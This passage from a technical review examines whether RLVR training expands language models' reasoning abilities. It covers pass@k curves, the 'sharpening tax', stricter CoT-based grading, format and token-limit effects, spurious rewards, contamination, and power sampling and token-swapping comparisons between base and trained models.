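But ProRL kept its advantage on four tasks, which were graph colouring with 20 points, a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a dice task and a task called boxnet. Wu and colleagues think that on these tasks, training really did expand what the model could produce in a feasible number of samples. They suggest that the base model could already do parts of each task but rarely combined them correctly. They think some of the gain on dice and boxnet came from following the required format more reliably.

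These four tasks are the best evidence in this group of studies that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't previously solve through repeated sampling. They also fit the theory that practice on related problems can make a rare combination of steps common. They don't support the broader claim that long training generally expands the set of problems a model can solve, because the same model got worse on most other tests.

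### Agentic tasks

Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so RLVR may have had little to add there. It should have more to add on tasks that require an agent to use tools over many turns, since records of such tasks are rarer in pretraining text. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 14 pairs of open models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and the version its developer had released after further training.

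They used two benchmarks that test calling software tools and one that tests finding and buying products in a simulated online shop. Because pretrained models don't produce the required format on their own, the researchers added a simple harness, a program with no solved examples that describes the tools in the prompt and converts the model's text into tool calls. In a test with eight of the base models, the harness raised average pass@32 on one tool benchmark from 15% to 49%, which again shows that a format problem can easily look like a missing ability.

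With the harness, most of the base models overtook the released versions when given enough attempts. The largest Gemma base model solved over 85% of the shopping tasks within 128 attempts, while the released version solved 56%. The released version solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, up from 0% for the base model, but it never solved 44% of them, up from 12.4%. Larger base models caught up in fewer attempts. On the shopping tasks, the largest Gemma base model needed about three, while the smallest had not caught up after 128.

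Oh and colleagues summarise such curves in a single number. They first measure how much a model gains from retries, up to a budget of K attempts:

$$S(K)=\frac{\text{pass@}K-m}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

Here m is the average of pass@k for k from 1 to K − 1. The "sharpening tax" is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the trained one. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

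A positive tax doesn't always mean that the base model solves more tasks. Suppose the base model scores 20% with one attempt and 32% with two, while the trained model scores 60% and 64%. With K = 2, S is 12/80 = 0.15 for the base model and 4/40 = 0.10 for the trained one, so the tax is positive even though the trained model scores far higher with either one or two attempts. The figure of 36 out of 42 shows that retries usually help the trained models less, but determining which model solves more tasks requires the pass@k curves.

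The released models are also not a clean test of RLVR, because their developers haven't fully disclosed the training, which may include fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences. Oh and colleagues switched off the models' optional "thinking mode", in which the models reason at length before answering. When the researchers switched it on for two models on one benchmark, the scores improved but the base models still caught up.

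For a more direct test, they ran reinforcement learning themselves on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. They used two small puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and averaged five runs of 200 steps:

| | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
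| PPO with adaptive temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO with adaptive temperature | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

The adaptive method samples at a higher temperature on prompts the model keeps failing and at a lower one on prompts it has mastered. It improved both measures in every case, so some of the loss is avoidable. All four trained versions still solved fewer puzzles than the base model within 128 attempts.

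### Small models, short training and finite samples

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the researchers' own training runs lasted a few hundred steps. ProRL trained for much longer, but on a very small model. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues said they had found the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which they considered close to the strongest reasoning models of the time. They still limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. Oh and colleagues found that larger models cross over sooner, which gives no reason to expect the pattern to disappear with size alone, but they too leave open whether much heavier reinforcement learning would change it.

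The starting point can matter as much as the amount of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from the pretrained model, but after fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions that reinforcement learning would otherwise have had to find. The choice of training problems matters too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR sometimes raised pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, with a slight loss on average. A curriculum of problems at the edge of the model's ability raised it more consistently.

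The benchmarks leave little room for improvement at large k. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics tests, ProRL's base model solved 1,411 of 1,547 problems when it had thousands of attempts, so the trained model could have gained at most 136, and it gained 9. A harder test set would give new abilities more chance to show, but detecting the base model's rare successes would then take even more samples. Two models given the same number of samples may also use different amounts of computation, since one may write much longer answers.

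## What the benchmark gains consist of

A benchmark counts a problem as solved when the model gives the right answer within its token limit and in a form the grading program accepts. RLVR can therefore raise a score without making the model any better at mathematics, for example by teaching it to finish sooner or to mark its final answer clearly. Scores can also overstate the base model's ability, because some of its right answers may be lucky guesses. Several groups have tried to measure these effects separately.

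### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Base models often catch up with their RLVR versions on pass@k when k is large, but pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts gives the right answer, however the model got it. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that correct answers reached by luck hide a real improvement. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and that its centre was on the curve, but still got the correct answer, 480.

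A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c, the number of correct samples, includes only those that meet both conditions. Suppose 3 of 10 samples have the right answer but only 1 of those has sound reasoning. With K = 5, ordinary pass@k is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, while CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

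There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as a judge. It checked each solution three times, and the researchers report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. If the judge accepted 10% of flawed solutions and its errors were independent, 27% of flawed solutions would pass at least once but only 0.1% would pass all three times. But a model that overlooks a mistake once may well overlook it again, so the share passing all three times could be higher. The researchers also read some of the cases where the base model got a few right answers but the judge rejected all of its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge.

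One study compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k. However, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. This lead held at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and it was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

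These gains at every k come from one pair of models and two small test sets. There was no improvement on Minerva, and the difference was smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. When RLVR started from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter measure showed no clear gap in mathematics at large k. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as errors, so a base model that writes tersely could lose credit for sound solutions.

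Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions themselves. They took the hardest problems each model could still solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%, and looked for at least one correct answer with correct reasoning. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 problems, leaving out a seventh that was unclear, and 4 of the trained model's 6.

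In this check, luck explained few of the base model's successes, and no more than it explained of the trained model's. But only a few of the problems were at competition level, and Yue and colleagues did not test AIME 2025, where Wen and colleagues found their largest gap.

Luck matters much less in programming. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RLVR model, stayed ahead of its distilled base on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues tested other models on programming tasks and found that the base models overtook the RLVR models as k grew. Lucky answers therefore can't explain the whole disagreement about large k.

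### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

RLVR checks only the result, but it can still favour sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove this under the assumption that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often (with probability α) than unsound reasoning does (with probability β). If a share p of a large group of rollouts has sound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

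$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{unsound}}=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If a fraction p = 0.2 of rollouts use sound reasoning, and sound and unsound rollouts reach the right answer with probabilities α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, then sound rollouts get an average normalized advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36. Training then makes sound reasoning more common. If unsound reasoning reached the right answer just as often, α would equal β and both averages would be zero.

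When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but for a typical one of those questions, the judge still found flaws in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. These flaws remain because GRPO provides no training signal once every rollout in a group has the correct answer.

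They also fine-tuned the original base model on solutions from different stages of RLVR training. Later solutions made better training material, and the model trained on the final ones nearly matched the RLVR model's first-attempt accuracy. This result, which doesn't depend on the judge, supports their view that the text of the reasoning had improved.

A correct chain of thought may still contribute little to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model answer. If the answer was already as likely as after the full reasoning, the rest made no difference. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the remainder to another model, GPT-4o mini. If that model reached the same answer with and without the question, they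 counted the reasoning as sufficient.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 40 puzzle tasks from Reasoning Gym. RLVR raised accuracy, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

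These puzzles differ from competition mathematics, where a small model can seldom produce the answer immediately. The results fit the theorem, since a model whose answer is fixed in advance gets the same reward whatever it writes before giving it. Yu and colleagues remedied the problem either by fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions before RLVR or by adding rewards for the two qualities they measured.

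### Finishing, reliability and reach

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it scores zero on a problem if it reaches the token limit first. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separates the effect of this limit from the other effects in 20 released RLVR models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

A benchmark gain can be split into finishing, the part that comes from answering before the limit more often, and reliability, the part that comes from being right more often among finished answers. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After RLVR, it finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 76.5%. Yang calculates the finishing part by multiplying the change in finishing rate by the new accuracy, which gives 0.30 × 0.85, or 25.5 points. The reliability part is the change in accuracy times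 the old finishing rate, 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 points. Together they add up to the gain of 28.5 points.

Reach is the gain from problems the base model couldn't solve, minus the loss from problems the trained model couldn't solve. Yang counts a problem as unsolved if the model finished all eight of its sampled answers and got every one wrong. Suppose a test has 100 problems. If the trained model is right half the time on two problems that the base model left unsolved, those two add 1 point. If the base model is right half the time on one problem that the trained model left unsolved, that subtracts half a point, so reach is 0.5 points. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the remaining problems, so that nothing is counted twice.

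With answers limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the combined score change from finishing and reliability, counting losses as well as gains. This share was 92% on MATH-500 and 71% on a set of 300 physics problems. Some models lost points because RLVR had taught them to write longer answers.

Much of this advantage disappeared when the base models had a higher token limit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the base models with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

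RLVR also improved accuracy when length was not an obstacle. For 16 of the 20 models, the base version finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the length limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by about 3 points on average, while the share of answers finished hardly changed.

Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and 5 of them (3.5%) held up. For 121 of the cases, Yang drew 56 more samples from the base model, which then solved 87. In another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to solve the problem when Yang generated the answers again, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, which left 3. Yang read the other 23 cases without drawing more samples, and 2 of those held up.

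Eight samples are too few to judge reliably whether a model can solve a problem, since a base model with a 10% success rate on it will fail all eight times 43% of the time. Drawing extra samples was an important correction, but Yang did so only for physics problems.

The definition also makes new abilities harder to detect. If the base never gets a problem right but leaves even one of its eight answers unfinished, Yang counts any gain on it as finishing or reliability. In the 16 model pairs Yang checked for this, such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base usually finished, and about a third where it often didn't. Even with 64,000 tokens, the bases solved fewer than half of the ones the trained models got right. If Yang had counted these problems as unsolved, the reach of the second version of ProRL at its 8,000-token training limit would have been 6.7 points. Two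 of the five new solves that held up also came from that model.

All 20 base models had already learned to write long chains of thought, through distillation or other training. This left less for RLVR to add, so we can infer little from the results about its effect on a model that has only been pretrained. The RLVR training was also mainly on mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1% of the RLVR data for nearly all the models with a reported data mix.

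### Answers in the right format

Some of the trained model's apparent gain in reliability is better formatting, because Yang's grading program was strict. Language models compared one solution marked right and one marked wrong for each of 40 problems that the trained model got right more often than its base model did. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the program had graded it.

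Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the effect of formatting by grading an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer inside the specified tags, while lenient grading ignored the tags. A short GRPO run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of answers with tags from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so the model had mostly learned to put answers it could already work out inside the tags.

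The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to look for what had changed inside the network. The features RLVR had strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic operators, step breaks and the marks around formulas. When the researchers strengthened these features in the base model without changing its parameters, strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as after RLVR.

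Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, an improvement that formatting can't explain. The formatting changes had come first, with about 86% of the strengthening complete within 50 steps.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong under greedy decoding before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single samples were correct, so it could already solve these problems some of the time. On a harder benchmark, RLVR might have led the model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with repeated sampling.

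### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. This suggests that RLVR did not teach the model new mathematics, which would probably take many problems to learn.

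Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it but had trouble with the final cube root. The answer stored with the problem was also slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on one problem but sampled 1,024 answers at every step, so the model attempted it more than a million times. It soon got the training problem right almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning on the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

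A problem about wind can't teach a model the geometry and number theory in MATH-500, so the model must have learned them earlier. The researchers attribute much of the gain from some single problems, and from the full training set, to better formatting. Training on one problem also produced large gains in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a distilled DeepSeek model, so the gains don't depend on using Qwen's mathematics models.

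### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. The first version of their paper gives these gains on MATH-500:

| What the reward depended on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
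| Matching the correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must come from something else. Correct rewards may still have taught the model more than the other 7.7 points, because the two kinds of training may improve it in different ways. But a 20-point gain on this test with this model is not enough to show that the model has learned new mathematics.

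Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base model scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised tests, and concluded that some papers had understated the base scores. If a base model scores badly only because of the prompt or the format, almost any training that fixes the problem will seem to produce a large gain.

Training with purely random rewards can strengthen habits that are already common in a model's answers. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, without which the pushes for and against each answer should cancel out on average. If the rule allows a relative change of 20%, GRPO stops pushing up a token with a probability of 2% once it reaches 2.4%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, above the maximum of 100%, so the limit never stops it. In Qwen2.5-Math, they point to the habit of reasoning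 in the style of computer code.

### Problems the model may have seen before

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems in pretraining, and that almost any training could help it recall the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

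To avoid this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards gave stable improvements on these. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to explain why the base model scored so poorly if it had already memorised the answers. It suggests that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 switch from reasoning to recall.

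*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a useful signal. On its account, the benefit depends on how good the model already is, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using two public checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2 7B. One was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6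 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The best of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised them. Both versions trained on the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using. However, its average gain was small, and identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

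Another experiment replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score of a slightly later version of OLMo-2 on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn, so it presumably prompted a way of working that the model had already learned.

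Contamination also affects the comparisons at large k. If a base model saw a problem in training, it may recall the solution in one of its hundreds of samples. The problem is then counted as one the base model could already solve, which makes RLVR appear not to have extended its abilities. This is one reason to give more weight to tests published after the base model's training cutoff.

### Which results are specific to Qwen

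The large gains from random rewards on MATH-500 are specific to the Qwen2.5-Math models. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The evidence of memorised test problems also comes from Qwen2.5. Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can sometimes help other models, but under different conditions and much less predictably.

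It is unclear whether other results are specific to Qwen, because researchers have hardly tested them on other models. Du and colleagues used only small Qwen models, Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B and distilled versions of Qwen, and most of Yang's base models were also Qwen. Yu and colleagues included a Llama model, but their main results come from Qwen2.5.

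## Attempts to recover the gains from the base model without training it

If RLVR only makes likely answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should work as well as training it. Several groups have tried this without a checker, and mostly without changing the model's parameters. They recovered much of the gain on moderately hard problems but little or none of it on competition problems. Recovering the full gain would show that the base model already had the ability, but a shortfall is harder to interpret because the sampling method may be inadequate.

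### Sharpening whole answers

Most of these attempts use a power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

If one answer is twice as likely as another under the base model, raising both probabilities to the power α = 4 makes it 16 times as likely. The formula contains no reward, so it favours answers that are more probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct.

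Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. Opening B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one ending. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so it picks A 69% of the time. Power sampling weights complete answers. The ten that start with A have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the one that starts with B has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so power sampling picks B 82% of the time.

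Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that power sampling helps with reasoning because it avoids wrong early steps that look plausible but lead only to low-probability continuations.

The same preference can also lower accuracy. If the ten endings of A all reach the right answer in different ways and B is a single common mistake, the base model is right 60% of the time, but power sampling is right only 18%. A majority vote over the base model's final answers would produce the right answer.

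### How the samplers work

The sum in the formula runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities. The algorithm takes an answer y, picks a random position in it and has the base model rewrite everything from there on, which gives a new answer y′. It then switches to y′ with probability

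$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

where q is the probability of proposing one answer when starting from the other. If the rewrites came from ordinary sampling, the algorithm would always accept a more probable answer, and at α = 4 it would accept one half as probable one time in eight. After enough rewrites, the answers follow the power distribution.

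Karan and Du build each answer in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after each block. For answers of average length on MATH500, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method. It proves that the power distribution gives each next token its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on what can follow the token. In the earlier example, the ten endings after A have probabilities of 0.1 each, so A's factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while B's is 1. Multiplying the weights of 0.36 and 0.16 by these factors gives 0.036 and 0.16, as before. The method estimates the factors by generating eight continuations for each of eight candidates. In the slowest case, the method cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22.

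Both groups compared power sampling with GRPO models trained on mathematics problems. They tested mathematics, programming (HumanEval, the 164 problems written for Codex) and graduate-level science (GPQA, a multiple-choice test). The table gives accuracy with one final answer per problem, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
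| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Majority vote of 16 answers | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

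On MATH500, power sampling came within about four points of GRPO. Sampling at a low temperature alone recovered more than half of GRPO's gain, and for the mathematics model, majority voting did slightly better than GRPO. These Qwen models may have seen the MATH500 problems in pretraining. Memorised solutions are highly probable, so this could inflate the scores of any method that searches for probable text.

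Power sampling beat GRPO on programming, but the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so the comparison did not test RLVR for programming. Power sampling's largest lead in Karan and Du's experiments, about 60 points on HumanEval, came with the small model Phi-3.5-mini. GRPO had barely raised this model's mathematics score, from 40.0% to 40.6%, and had made its programming worse. When asked to select the strings that begin with a given prefix, for example, the trained model's code checked for the prefix written twice. Beating this model is therefore weak evidence of what a successful RLVR run adds.

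The answers from both power sampling and GRPO had high probability under the base model, which fits Yue and colleagues' perplexity result. Power sampling's answers were more varied, though, and its pass@k on MATH500 matched the base model's at large k, where GRPO's was lower. When Ji and colleagues also applied power sampling to a model already trained with GRPO, its MATH500 score rose by only one point, as expected if GRPO had already done much of the sharpening.

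### Selecting probable text

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. The probabilities of long passages differ so much that at high α the Metropolis–Hastings sampler almost always keeps the more probable of two passages and gets stuck. They also examined Power-SMC, a sampler that extends many partial answers in parallel and copies the ones with the highest weights. In one run with 64 parallel answers, the final answers came from only six distinct beginnings.

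A much cruder method did about as well. It generates 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. It therefore seems that the benefit comes from selecting probable text and that sampling from the exact distribution matters little.

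To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. Under a KL penalty, the optimal model is proportional to q·e^(βr), where q is the base model and r is the reward. If the reward is log q, this becomes q^(1+β), the power distribution with α = 1 + β. Power sampling therefore approximates sampling from the model that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded the base model's confidence instead of correctness.

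The results were mixed. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini scored lower on MATH500 than with Power-SMC. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached their target distribution.

Training can also build the benefit of power sampling into a model's parameters without a checker. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) used power sampling to generate answers to 500 mathematics problems, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them by next-token prediction. With ordinary sampling, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At low temperature, the trained model reached 72.2%, about the same as power sampling from the original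 model. So a gain from training need not come from learning which answers are correct.

### Power sampling on competition problems

MATH500 is fairly easy for these models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also tested power sampling on AIME problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without fine-tuning it first, and applied power sampling to the original model with Karan and Du's settings. Answers from each method could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

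On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling recovered about 18% of GRPO's gain, and for two other pairs of models it recovered 19% and 27%. Karan and Du had recovered far more. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the model's output.

There was no consistent gain on AIME. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

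| | Always the likeliest token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| 4B model, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| 8B model, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 8B model, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Some of this failure is due to the sampler. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text may keep producing it. The results show that this sampler can't replace RLVR on hard problems, but they don't show that the base model can't solve them. With 256 attempts per problem, the 4B base model solved about 62% of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

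### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model choose a few of the tokens. At each step, both models receive the text generated so far. If they agree on the most probable next token, the base model samples a token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplies its most probable token.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer. Accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. Token replacement recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The answers also grew nearly as long as the trained model's, because each replacement token changes what the base model writes next.

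All these answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Making the base model start with "Alright" and then continue on its own raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have prompted a way of working that the base model already knew. The size of this effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

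Replacing later tokens as well added another 5.2 points. Some of the trained model's tokens introduced a check. In one successful answer, the base model had reached a total of 809 when the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the text then discussed double-counting. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write it wherever a section heading followed a formula reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. About three-quarters of the replacements in the successful answers the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording.

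The combination also did well with many attempts. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Each method had the same number of attempts, although the combination runs both models at every token.

Choosing whole answers at random from the two models, 92% of them from the trained one, gave a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The advantage therefore came from combining the models within an answer. The benchmark comparisons at large k test the trained model alone, so they can underestimate the value of the choices it has learned. More problems are solved when the base model writes the rest of an answer around those choices.

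### Swapping tokens in both directions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, swapped tokens in both directions, which they call cross-sampling. At each position, they measured how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities were. Where the difference exceeded a threshold, they drew the token from the other model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it, one from SimpleRL-Zoo and one trained with DAPO. These are the results for AIME 2024:

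| RLVR version | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

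Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers produced the whole gain, and replacing a similarly small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's removed it. The base model's replacements mostly looked reasonable in context, but they led to errors later in the answer.

The trained models rarely chose tokens to which the base model gave a low probability. Even at the positions where a trained model differed most from the base model, its first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may still matter for the gain.

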